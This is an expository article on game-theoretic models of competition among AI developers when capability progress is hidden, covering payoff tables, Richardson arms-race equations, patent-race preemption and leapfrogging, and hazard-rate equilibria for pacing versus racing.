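# Arms-race dynamics among AI developers when capability progress is hidden

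## The race and the terms used to model it

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They repeatedly decide how much computing power to put into the next training run, the computation that produces a new model. Suppose two developers face that decision in the same month. A larger run will probably produce a more capable model, which brings in revenue and strengthens the developer's position against the other. It may also bring the developers closer to building a system that nobody knows how to control. Neither developer knows what the other has built, because each uses its newest models internally for a while before releasing them. A developer that waits may lose its lead if its rival is close behind. But if both go ahead when each would have waited had the other done so, they take a risk that neither wanted.

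Economists and political scientists study such decisions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For AI, they have borrowed from older work on arms races between states and research races between firms.

In an arms race, each side cares about its position relative to its rival and answers the rival's build-up with its own. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), traced the problem to the lack of any authority that can make and enforce rules between states. Even states that are content with the status quo may arm, because holding back alone could be disastrous. The comparison with AI companies is imperfect, since governments could make and enforce rules for them. Where those rules are missing or weak, companies are in much the same position as states.

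A research race adds a prize for arriving first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list what an early lead could bring an AI company: a larger share of the market, customers who find it hard to switch, and priority access to scarce chips, data and researchers. They also acknowledge that latecomers can copy the leader's research cheaply, and that the race may have no finish line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. In that case, developers earn money during the race instead of at its end. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model each developer as earning a stream of profit that rises with its own capability (how much its best model can do, treated as a single number) and falls with its rival's. They assume that the first effect is stronger, so if both developers advance equally,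 both earn more.

Unlike older work on research races, the same paper includes a danger that the rivals share. A disaster ends both developers' profits, whichever of them caused it. A developer that falls behind therefore has to fear that its rival's next training run will either put it further behind or cause a disaster, and a developer that pulls ahead still has to fear the disaster.

### Two payoff tables

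In the simplest games, each developer can either race or slow down. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's. When a developer knows its rival's choice, only the ranking of its own payoffs affects what it does.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A race between two competitors, A and B, can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma in which each chooses whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses these numbers to set out a position it rejects, that major powers should hurry to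 build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task.

Their objections change the numbers. A race makes catastrophe more likely, so they lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1. A lead in AI may not give its owner mastery over everyone else, so they lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3. That is not quite enough to make slowing down attractive. With those values A does equally well by racing or slowing down when B slows down, and better by racing when B races, so it still has no positive reason to hold back. The game changes character if racing alone is worth less than slowing down together, for instance 2:

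| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A wants to slow down if B slows down, and to race if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

Which payoff table describes AI developers depends largely on the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a developer races whatever its rival does when the risk is low relative to the profit from continuing. When the risk is high, it stops if and only if its rival stops. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that states contemplating superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) are already in a stag hunt, because a race to build it threatens war and loss of control. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues are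 more guarded. In their game between two states, the answer depends on how bad each state considers an uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the value of winning, and they think the room for a stable pause is limited at present. These papers differ over the payoffs in the table, which game theory cannot supply.

Executives' public statements fit the stag hunt. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with this exchange. Such statements are weak evidence, though, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain if its rivals believed them and slowed down.

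A race is not always a dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both play safe, so without danger they are right to race. Mutual safety gives the higher expected total only once the risk that unsafe play can build up exceeds about 13 per cent.

The games in the two tables need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help, because even if A knows that B will slow down, A still races and gets 4. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine, legal liability or the loss of future cooperation. A penalty on racing worth more than 2 makes slowing down the best choice whatever the rival does. A penalty between 1 and 2 only turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

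In the stag hunt, A needs only to be confident enough that B will slow down. If *p* is A's estimate of the probability that B will do so, slowing down gives A an expected payoff of 3*p* and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A slows down if *p* is above one half. If greater danger cuts the payoff of racing alone from 2 to 1, the threshold drops to one third. Katzke and Futerman conclude from this kind of reasoning that inspection could sustain an agreement even if it were far from perfect. However, their conclusion depends on the payoff of slowing down alone. If that payoff were −3 instead of 0 in the second table, A would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that B would slow down.

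An inspector lets each side see what the other is doing without changing the payoffs, whereas a binding commitment changes the payoffs. Askell and colleagues note that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse does not hold. An agreement with inspectors and no penalties could therefore succeed in a stag hunt and fail in a prisoner's dilemma.

Askell and colleagues warn against reading too much into payoff tables this small. Companies can slow down by degrees, they can neglect safety without intending to, and a rival may be unable to tell whether they have kept an agreement. Developers also interact repeatedly, so one that expects to lose future cooperation by racing now may face something closer to a stag hunt, even if each round alone is a prisoner's dilemma.

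### Equilibrium, hazard and discounting

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The basic version is the Nash equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would each rather be together than at their favourite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma above has one Nash equilibrium, in which both developers race. The stag hunt has two in which each developer makes a definite choice, both racing and both slowing down, and the definition doesn't determine which will occur.

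In a game played over time, a Nash equilibrium may rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring each player's plan to remain its best choice after any course of events. For example, A might announce that it will keep racing even if B stops. If the danger has grown so large that A would then do better to stop too, B can disregard the announcement.

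Markov equilibrium is a narrower concept, in which each player's choice depends only on the current position and not on how the players reached it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh define the position by the two developers' capabilities and a safety threshold, the capability level that current safety knowledge can handle without added risk. If both developers are at that threshold, they choose the same speeds whether or not one of them broke a promise a year earlier. This simplifies the mathematics considerably, but it leaves out grudges, because past conduct affects choices only where it has changed a developer's capability.

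Bayesian equilibrium applies to games with private information, which one player has and the other does not. Each player does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs must be consistent with how each possible type of opponent would behave. In the stag hunt, suppose each developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will race no matter what. Even if B would slow down in every other case, A can be only 40 per cent confident that B will slow down, which is below the one half A needs to slow down itself. A therefore races, and B races for the same reason, although both may have been willing to slow down.

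The hazard rate is the rate at which a disaster arrives, given that none has happened yet. It affects how a developer weighs profit now against disaster later. With a constant hazard of 2 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for ten years is e^(−0.02 × 10), about 82 per cent. If the hazard λ changes over time, the chance of avoiding disaster until date *t* is exp(−∫λ ds), with the integral running from 0 to *t*.

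Discounting means valuing later profits less than present ones. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a profit ten years away is worth about 61 per cent of the same profit today. The hazard reduces the value of future profits in the same way, so the two rates can be added together. A constant profit of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/0.05 = 20 with no hazard, and 1/0.07, or about 14.3, with a permanent hazard of 2 per cent a year. A developer interested only in profit would accept that hazard for a capability gain that raised its profits by more than 40 per cent. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a rise of more than 20 per cent would be enough.

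Fudenberg and Koh count disaster this way, as lost profit. They note that developers who also took society's losses into account would be easier to restrain. Their two papers differ in where the hazard comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, development itself creates the hazard, so the danger ends when both developers stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the hazard lasts as long as the frontier, the highest capability any developer has reached, is above the safety threshold, so some risk remains during a pause until safety research catches up.

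### Hidden capability, doubted intentions and unenforceable promises

Scholars of war distinguish private information about a state's strength or resolve from commitment problems, in which a deal that all sides want fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both ideas to states and argues that the commitment problem is more serious. For AI developers, it also helps to separate private information about a rival's capability from private information about its intentions, since these are different things to find out.

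Hidden capability can prevent two developers, A and B, from slowing down together even when neither objects to the other's aims. Suppose A knows that B has the preferences of the stag hunt and would slow down if A did. A still cannot see how advanced B's internal models are, or whether B has actually stopped training. A might slow down and learn months later that it had done so alone. Disclosure and inspection directly address this uncertainty.

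They do much less to resolve doubts about intentions. A could have a full account of B's chips and models and still not know whether B would stop as the danger grew. States have the same difficulty. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits Jervis with explaining how states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock 2023) considers two companies that publish the same ethical commitments, one sincerely and one to please customers and regulators. Nobody can observe the intention behind either document, but outsiders can look for conduct that an insincere company would find difficult or expensive to imitate.

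An unenforceable promise is a problem even when A knows everything. Suppose A can see all of B's models and knows B's preferences exactly, and those preferences are the ones in the prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would sign an agreement to slow down, because it would raise each one's payoff from 2 to 3. But each could then get 4 by breaking the agreement while the other complied. Since A already has full information, further inspection would not help unless a breach brought a penalty or gave A time to respond.

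In practice the three can be hard to tell apart. In January 2026 Amodei said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down. An agreement may be unenforceable because nobody would notice a breach, or because nobody would punish a known breach. Better monitoring would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

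## How one scaling step changes a rival's next step

Developers make a new choice with every training run and every data centre, and each choice changes what their rivals face next. A payoff table leaves this out because it records only a single choice by each developer. One developer's larger run may push a rival to build more or persuade the rival that it can't catch up. Models of arms races mostly describe the first response, while models of research races often describe the second.

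### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who turned to the study of war, described an arms race between two nations with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here *x* and *y* are the two nations' levels of armament, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. The constants *k* and *l* measure how strongly each nation builds in response to the other's arms. The constants *a* and *b* measure the fatigue and expense of maintaining existing forces, which *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes as "internal brakes". The constants *g* and *h* represent grievances, which lead a nation to arm regardless of what the other side has, and are negative for a contented nation.

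For AI developers, *x* could be developer A's installed computing power. Then *k* is how much A adds because B has more, *a* is the burden of running and replacing what A owns, and *g* covers every reason to build that is unrelated to B, such as customer demand.

Whether the race settles down depends on how the responses feed into each other. If B raises its level by one unit and holds it there, A eventually settles *k*/*a* units higher. B then responds to A's increase, and after a full round the original unit has produced a further *kl*/*ab* units on B's side. When *ab* is greater than *kl*, each round is smaller than the one before, and the two sides settle at

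x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl).

When *ab* is less than *kl*, each round is larger than the one before.

If *a* = *b* = 1, *g* = *h* = 1, and reactions are mild (*k* = *l* = 0.5), both sides settle at (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.25) = 2. If they start at zero and time is measured in years, each reaches about 1.26 after two years and 1.99 after ten. They would settle at 1 if they ignored each other, so the mutual reaction doubles the level at which they settle.

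With *k* = *l* = 1.5, *kl* is 2.25 and the brakes are too weak to stop growth. Each side reaches about 3.4 after two years and 295 after ten, and keeps growing without limit. The formula for the settling point now gives −2, which can't be a quantity of weapons. Richardson allowed for negative levels by subtracting trade from armaments, so two nations with more trade than arms have levels below zero.

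The race can escalate without limit even if neither side has a grievance. When *k* and *l* are still 1.5 but *g* = *h* = −1, so that both nations are content, there is an unstable balance at 2 each. If both start at 1.9, they disarm, but if both start at 2.1, they build without limit. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness. Rapid building by two AI developers is therefore poor evidence that either wants to dominate the other.

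His equations also imply that if both sides scrap all their weapons while *g* and *h* are still positive, each begins to rebuild at once. A joint pause in AI development would face the same pressure if customers and investors still wanted better models.

A nation may care less about its rival's level than about the gap between them. Richardson also modelled this case, replacing *ky* with *K*(*y* − *x*), and found that the levels always settle. In the example with *K* = 1.5, *a* = 1 and *g* = 1, two equal sides have no gap to close, so both end at 1, the level each would reach without a rival. He concluded that a wish to keep level could not explain arms races by itself, because arms races do occur. If each side instead wants a clear lead, aiming for twice the other's level, the equations reproduce the runaway case above, and both reach 295 after ten years.

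The nations in Richardson's model respond to current arms levels without considering whether their next purchase will provoke or discourage the other side. The race has no finish line, so nobody wins or gives up. Each nation must also know the other's level at every moment, because *ky* is a response to the true value of *y*, so a developer cannot respond this way to a rival's AI model that it has never heard of.

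Counting weapons also leaves out research, which became a much larger part of military rivalry after Richardson's test case, the years before the First World War. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) reports that research and development took less than 1 per cent of the major powers' military spending on average before the Second World War, and that the share later rose to 11–13 per cent. One successful project could make a rival's existing arsenal far less useful, so it matters who succeeds first. The American missile defence plan of the 1980s, had it worked, might have made Soviet nuclear weapons far less useful.

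### A race solved from the end

Suppose two developers, A and B, are competing for a prize of 10. Each needs two steps to reach it, and each step costs 4. They take turns, starting with A, and on each turn a developer either takes one step or does nothing. If both do nothing on consecutive turns, the race ends without a winner. Each can see how many steps the other has taken.

Solving such a game starts at the end. The payoffs in the table exclude money the developers have already spent.

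| Steps A still needs | Steps B still needs | Whose turn | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | Take the last step, for 10 − 4 = 6 |
| 1 | 2 | B | Quit, because A will finish before B can |
| 2 | 2 | A | Take a step; B quits, and A earns 10 − 8 = 2 |

So A takes one step, B never moves, and A finishes at its next turn. A's first step decides the race. Before it, A and B differ only in that A moves first. After it, A can win the whole prize by spending 4 more, while B could win only by spending 8, and only if A stopped, which it has no reason to do. If B takes a step anyway, A completes the race and B loses 4.

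Richardson's equations predict the opposite response, since one side's build-up always makes the other build more. The responses differ because only one developer can win the prize and B can foresee how the race will end.

This result depends on B seeing A's position. Suppose B doesn't know whether A is still racing, but will find out after paying for one step. B goes on to win and earns 2 if A has dropped out, but loses 4 if A is still racing. If *p* is the probability that A has dropped out, B expects 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*), so it takes the step only if *p* is above two thirds. If B wrongly believed that A had given up, it would therefore enter a race it is bound to lose, and the two would spend 12 between them on a prize of 10. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, suggests a related way for both players to stay active, in which neither knows the other's costs and each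 keeps going while it remains hopeful.

Osborne also solves a longer race in which a player can speed up. The prize is worth between 6 and 7, one step costs 1, and two steps in the same turn cost 4. When both players are three steps from the end, the first to move takes one step at a time, at a total cost of 3, and the other gives up. The leader can move this slowly only because it could respond to a challenge. If the rival took a step, the leader would take two at once, bringing its total spending to 5. A leader with a credit limit of 3 could not do this, so the limit might change the outcome even though the leader would spend only 3 if unchallenged. For AI developers, this means that money a company could raise can influence its rivals before the company spends any of it.

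A developer that has already spent money on a race may rationally continue even if it regrets entering. In Osborne's race, where each player needs four steps to finish, suppose the first player takes two steps and the second unexpectedly does the same. The first player should now pay another 4 to finish. It will have spent 8 on a prize worth less than 7, but quitting would lose the 4 it has already spent.

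Osborne's race simplifies the one analysed by Harris and Vickers (1985) in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. If the rival affects the winner's pace at all, it does so only in the first stage. Who wins depends on how much each competitor values the prize, how patient it is, how efficiently it makes progress and how far it has to go.

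Their later model, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), allows for luck in research, and rivalry lasts longer in it. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them narrows. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, reached the same conclusion about states developing a new weapon. On this account, a scaling step by the follower narrows the gap and speeds up both sides, whereas a further step by the leader widens the gap and slows both down.

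### Small head starts and sudden overtaking

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that an arbitrarily small lead can be decisive. In the paper's first model, two firms seek the same patent. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with its accumulated experience, and neither firm can research faster than the other. One firm alone would make a profit, but if both stayed in the race until the discovery, both would expect a loss.

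If one firm starts slightly earlier than the other, it will be the first to gain enough experience to break even whether or not its rival quits. From then on it will stay in the race, and the later starter, which has not reached that point, will have to quit. Both firms can work this out at the beginning, so the later starter drops out immediately, which economists call preemption. It does so even though research is partly luck and its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's.

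The argument fails if the follower can overtake, or leapfrog, the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues allow for this by dividing research into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary discovery before it can work on the patent, and its rivals learn of the discovery immediately.

Made-up numbers can illustrate their formulas. Suppose the patent is worth 100, each firm in the second stage finds it at a rate of 0.2 a year and at a cost of 10 a year, and profits are discounted at 5 per cent a year. A firm alone in that stage has an expected profit of (0.2 × 100 − 10)/(0.05 + 0.2) = 40. If a rival is also in that stage, the expected profit falls to (0.2 × 100 − 10)/(0.05 + 0.4), or about 22, because the rival may find the patent first.

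Now suppose both firms make the preliminary discovery at a rate of 0.2 a year, at a cost of 5 a year. Until one of them succeeds, the discovery is worth 40 to each, so each gains 0.2 × 40 − 5 = 3 a year on average and both race. Once one succeeds, the other can at best join it in the second stage, which is worth only 22.2. Continuing would lose it about half a unit a year on average (0.2 × 22.2 − 5), so it drops out. In this case the discovery decides the race, and starting slightly later does not force a firm out before then.

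A breakthrough in AI might discourage rivals less than this, since latecomers can often copy it and may still profit from coming second.

Delays in learning about a rival's progress also produce leapfrogging. In the third model of Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm takes zero, one or two steps per period without seeing the other's current choice. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader continues one step at a time. When the firms are level and not too far from the end, both take two steps. When they are one step apart, the follower might catch up before the leader notices, so both firms keep their choices unpredictable.

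Consider a prize of 10, where one step costs 1 and a two-step sprint costs 4. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If both finish in the same period, the higher total wins, and equal totals give each an even chance. If the leader always took a single step, the follower could sprint, tie, and earn 5 − 4 = 1 on average. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit, and the leader's extra step would waste money. In equilibrium, the leader sprints 20 per cent of the time, which makes the follower indifferent between sprinting and quitting. The follower sprints 60 per cent of the time and otherwise quits.

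Halving the delay before news arrives halves the largest gap at which a follower will still compete. As the delay shrinks to nothing, any lead is enough to make the follower quit. Secrecy therefore keeps followers in this race by giving them a chance to pass the leader unobserved. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) extends this idea by letting competitors' innovations improve over time without their rivals' knowledge.

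Openness among AI developers would not necessarily soon leave only one of them racing. Fudenberg and colleagues rely on a market that cannot support both firms, whereas several AI companies sell advanced models at the same time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from a developer's own progress, and may increase it. A contest for market share is one case they have in mind.

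A simple version of such a contest gives each developer a market share equal to its strength divided by the total strength of both. A developer with half the market that doubles its strength goes from 50 to 67 per cent, a gain of a third. One with a fifth of the market goes from 20 to 33 per cent, a gain of two thirds. In percentage points the smaller developer gains less, about 13 against 17, so it has less reason to pay a fixed amount for a training run. But if going ahead instead raises the risk that both developers lose all future profit, the proportional gain matters, and the smaller developer has more reason to continue.

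### What compute adds

The steps in these models are abstract. AI developers make progress partly by buying computing power and partly by finding better methods, and rivals respond differently to each.

A data centre is expensive to build, hard to hide and hard to repurpose. Once a developer has paid for one, the construction cost no longer affects the decision to use it, which depends only on the running costs and what the developer could earn by renting the machines to someone else. A rival therefore has less reason to hope that the developer will drop out. In the two-step race above, A's first payment of 4 had the same effect, because A could not get it back by quitting.

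Fudenberg and Tirole's *Capital as a Commitment* (1983) studies how firms can use investment of this kind against each other. A firm with a head start can install so much capital that its rival does best to stay smaller. The investment has to be costly to reverse, since the rival would otherwise expect the firm to sell the capital once competition became unprofitable. The rival also has to know about the investment before making its own decision.

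Chips and buildings meet those conditions only in part. An owner can lease its chips to other companies or use a data centre to serve existing customers instead of training a new model. A competitor can tell from the building how much computing power the owner could use, but not whether the next large training run has begun. The owner has committed to having capacity, but might keep all of it busy while holding back from training more capable models.

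A developer also cannot recover the money it spends on better algorithms. These can make every later training run more productive, which gives the developer a stronger reason to continue. But a secret discovery does not discourage rivals. If A's first step in the two-step race were a new training method and B knew nothing of it, B might start anyway and pay for a step that could not win. A would prefer B to know that A was ahead, but proving it might require A to reveal enough about the method for B to copy it and erase A's lead.

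Large visible investments can provoke a rival to match them, as Richardson described, or deter it, as Fudenberg and Tirole described. A new data centre may convince a distant follower to stop pursuing the most capable models, but lead a close rival to order its own. The race models suggest that the response depends on the size of the gap between the developers. An outsider who sees only the buildings may misjudge that gap, since the developer with less computing power could have the better algorithms.

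### Do leads last?

A lead discourages followers only if they expect it to last. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that heavy spending eventually buys very little advantage. They start from the observed relation between the computing power used in training, *C*, and a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. In their version, the lowest achievable loss is 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7, so each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 30 per cent of the loss above the floor of 1.7.

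They then compare a developer that spends $1,000 on every model with one at the frontier whose spending grows about 3.6-fold each year. For both, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms make the same computing power 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective computing power therefore grows about fourfold a year, and the frontier developer's grows about fourteenfold. With these figures, the difference in loss between their models rises to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the difference in spending keeps growing.

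The calculation depends on both developers having the same algorithms. If the frontier developer kept a year's algorithmic progress secret, it would have a further 2.8-fold advantage in effective computing power for as long as that progress stayed secret. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their argument applies to models trained by trial and error or on data generated by other models, since these models are no longer just approaching the limits of predicting human text.

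Their evidence from actual models is mixed. Commercial models in a fixed low price range scored very close to the best available on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. When they used the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) as a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap was constant or perhaps growing, but they call that comparison inconclusive.

Three of the same researchers returned to the question with two colleagues, and their answer now depends on how capability is measured. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap must close on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored from 0 to 100, if more computing power never lowers the score. Both developers eventually approach their highest scores, but the small one takes longer. On a measure without a maximum, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly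 than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which is extremely slow growth. They treat the length of task a model can complete as a measure on which a frontier developer can keep its advantage.

Two models can look close on one measure and far apart on another. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right is less than one percentage point behind a model that gets 99.9 per cent right. On a job with 100 independent steps, all of which must succeed, the weaker model finishes about 37 per cent of the time and the stronger about 90 per cent. A customer with short tasks might buy the cheaper model, while one with long tasks would pay a lot for the better one. Fogelson and colleagues expect leading capabilities to spread widely in some fields and to stay with a few rich developers in others.

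Followers have often caught up quickly. Fogelson and colleagues cite work showing that cheaper models with openly available weights, the files that let anyone run a model, often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. Such short delays give followers less reason to quit. They also reduce what a leader gains from its next step, unless most of the profit comes in the first few months or the step leads to another that followers can't copy.

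AI systems that help with AI research could create such a sequence of steps. A better model speeds up the research that produces its successor, so a lead might compound, depending on whether one measures it in capability or in time.

Suppose each developer's capability grows at a yearly rate equal to the square of its current level. The leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.8, a level the leader passed three months earlier. After six months the leader is at 2 and the follower at 1.33. After about eleven months (0.9 of a year) the leader is at 10 and the follower at 2.86. The ratio between them has risen from 1.25 to 3.5, but the follower is still exactly three months behind. Both are on the same curve, and the ratio has grown because the leader has reached a steeper part of it.

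The lead grows in months as well only if the leader gains something besides its faster research, such as revenue that buys more computing power than the follower can afford. Leaked methods, departing staff and published work tend to shorten the lead, because they let a follower skip research that the leader had to do. A three-month lead that never grows could still be decisive if capabilities were rising fast enough for the leader to secure the prize in that time, but customers might hardly notice it if capabilities were rising slowly.

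### Why parallel spending does not prove a reaction

AI developers have been increasing their spending in parallel for years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train deep-learning models grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. They attribute part of this growth to cheaper hardware and the rest to rising investment. Such growth does not by itself show that the companies are in an arms race, with each responding to the others.

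The companies would have raised their spending in step even if they had ignored each other, because they buy similar chips, read the same research on the returns to larger training runs, and raise money from investors whose enthusiasm rises and falls for the whole industry. In Richardson's equations, this is a rise in *g* and *h*, the terms that don't depend on either side's spending, with *k* and *l*, the strength of each side's response to the other, at zero.

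Richardson's own test has the same weakness. He treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other, and used their defence budgets from 1909 to 1913, which rose from a total of £199 million to £289 million. To simplify, he assumed that both sides had the same constants and added their equations together. The yearly increase in total spending, plotted against the total, should then lie on a straight line with a slope of *k* − *a*. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that his four points fell very close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 a year.

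That slope gives only the difference between *k* and *a*. Two alliances that reacted strongly to each other and were somewhat restrained by the cost could produce it. So could two that ignored each other and whose budgets grew faster the larger they became, which would make *k* zero and *a* negative. Adding the budgets together hid whether either alliance was responding to the other.

Looking at each alliance's budget separately gives some evidence of a reaction. The Franco-Russian budgets rose by £4.1 million, £8.4 million, £17.2 million and £21.7 million in successive years, while the German and Austrian budgets rose by £1.5 million, £1.7 million, £6.6 million and £28.6 million. The last German and Austrian jump came after the other side had begun to spend much more, as one would expect from a reaction. But the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913 alarmed both alliances, and could have led both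 to spend more without either responding to the other.

Timing is an even less reliable guide to who is reacting to whom among AI developers, because they plan data centres years ahead and try to anticipate their rivals' plans. A company may spend first because it expects a competitor to spend later. A reaction can also be a decrease, as when a follower cuts its budget after a rival's breakthrough. More convincing evidence would come from an accident that affected only one developer, such as a long delay in connecting a data centre to the power grid. If its rivals then changed their plans while demand and chip prices stayed the same, the change would be hard to explain except as a response.

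## When rivals who see each other race and when they slow down

In the race models described so far, a developer slows down when it has a comfortable lead or no hope of winning. A shared danger gives it another reason to slow down, but whether it does depends on what it expects its rival to do, even if each can see exactly how capable the other's models are. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, analyzes this case of full visibility and cites Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for the industry to "pace the frontier". No AI developer sees its rivals this clearly, but the assumption separates the obstacles to slowing down that secrecy creates from those that would remain without it.

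### Speeds, profits and a moving safety threshold

Two developers each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and each developer's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Racing means moving at speed 1. A developer can also pause at speed 0 and start again whenever it likes. The safety threshold advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do. Pacing means keeping up with the threshold without passing it.

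Danger begins only when the frontier passes the threshold. The hazard may then jump, grow as the frontier moves further past the threshold, or both. A follower adds no danger until it takes the lead.

Developer *i*, whose rival is *j*, earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), with α > β > 0.

Here *A*ᵢ and *A*ⱼ are the two capabilities. A developer's own racing makes its profit grow at rate α, and its rival's racing makes that profit shrink at rate β. Both profits grow at α − β if both developers race, and at *g*(α − β) if both pace. Development costs nothing, so slowing down saves no money. Counting the cost of computing power would make slowing down somewhat more attractive.

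Suppose α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2 and the discount rate *r* is 3, and both developers start level at the threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow at 0.5 and there is no hazard, so each expects discounted profits worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 times its current rate of profit. If both race, profits grow at 1 but the hazard λ adds to the discount rate, so the multiple is 1/(3 − 1 + λ). With a constant hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417, slightly more than pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, it is worth 0.345, less than pacing.

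These rates look high because the unit of time is long. If a discount rate of 3 stands for 10 per cent a year, one unit is 30 years and a hazard of 0.9 is 3 per cent a year. Pacing is then worth 12 years of current profit, and racing at that hazard is worth a little over 10.

### Two cutoffs and three regions

Fudenberg and Koh prove that two cutoffs determine which kinds of behaviour can be an equilibrium. The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β), which equals 0.5 in the example, and the upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, which equals 1.

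| Constant hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces while its rival races behind it | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.333 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two developers get from racing together. If the hazard is smaller than that, both prefer the race to permanent pacing, and neither can make the other keep pacing. A developer that starts level with its rival and races faces the same danger whether or not the rival follows, and the rival can never get ahead of it. At a hazard of 0.4, it therefore earns at least 0.417 whatever the rival does, more than the 0.400 it would earn from pacing. Racing in this case poses no dilemma for the developers, but it may well pose one for the public, since the calculation counts a disaster only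 as lost profit.

A developer that slows down alone gives up more than one that slows down with its rival, because it loses growth of (1 − *g*)α while its rival's progress erodes its profit as fast as before. Slowing down alone can therefore be worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard above the upper cutoff. The distance between the two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)β, is the harm done by a rival's extra speed, which is removed only when both slow down.

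Above the upper cutoff, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader at the threshold would gain by pacing for a while, even against a rival certain to race, because it values a period without danger more than the part of its lead it gives up.

The same cutoffs apply when the hazard grows as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh then compare them with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the growing one. The discount rate has no effect on the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, but when the hazard grows, patience favours pacing because patient developers give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

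Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because developers who pace then give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6. At a hazard of 0.4, where only racing was possible before, pacing becomes possible as well. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the developers can.

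### Why a lone slowdown can fail

At a hazard of 0.9, both developers would rather pace together than race together, but neither can achieve this by slowing down on its own. Suppose they are level at the threshold and A paces while B races. B pushes the frontier past the threshold, so A faces the full danger and also falls behind. A's expected payoff is 0.256 if it paces forever and 0.345 if it races.

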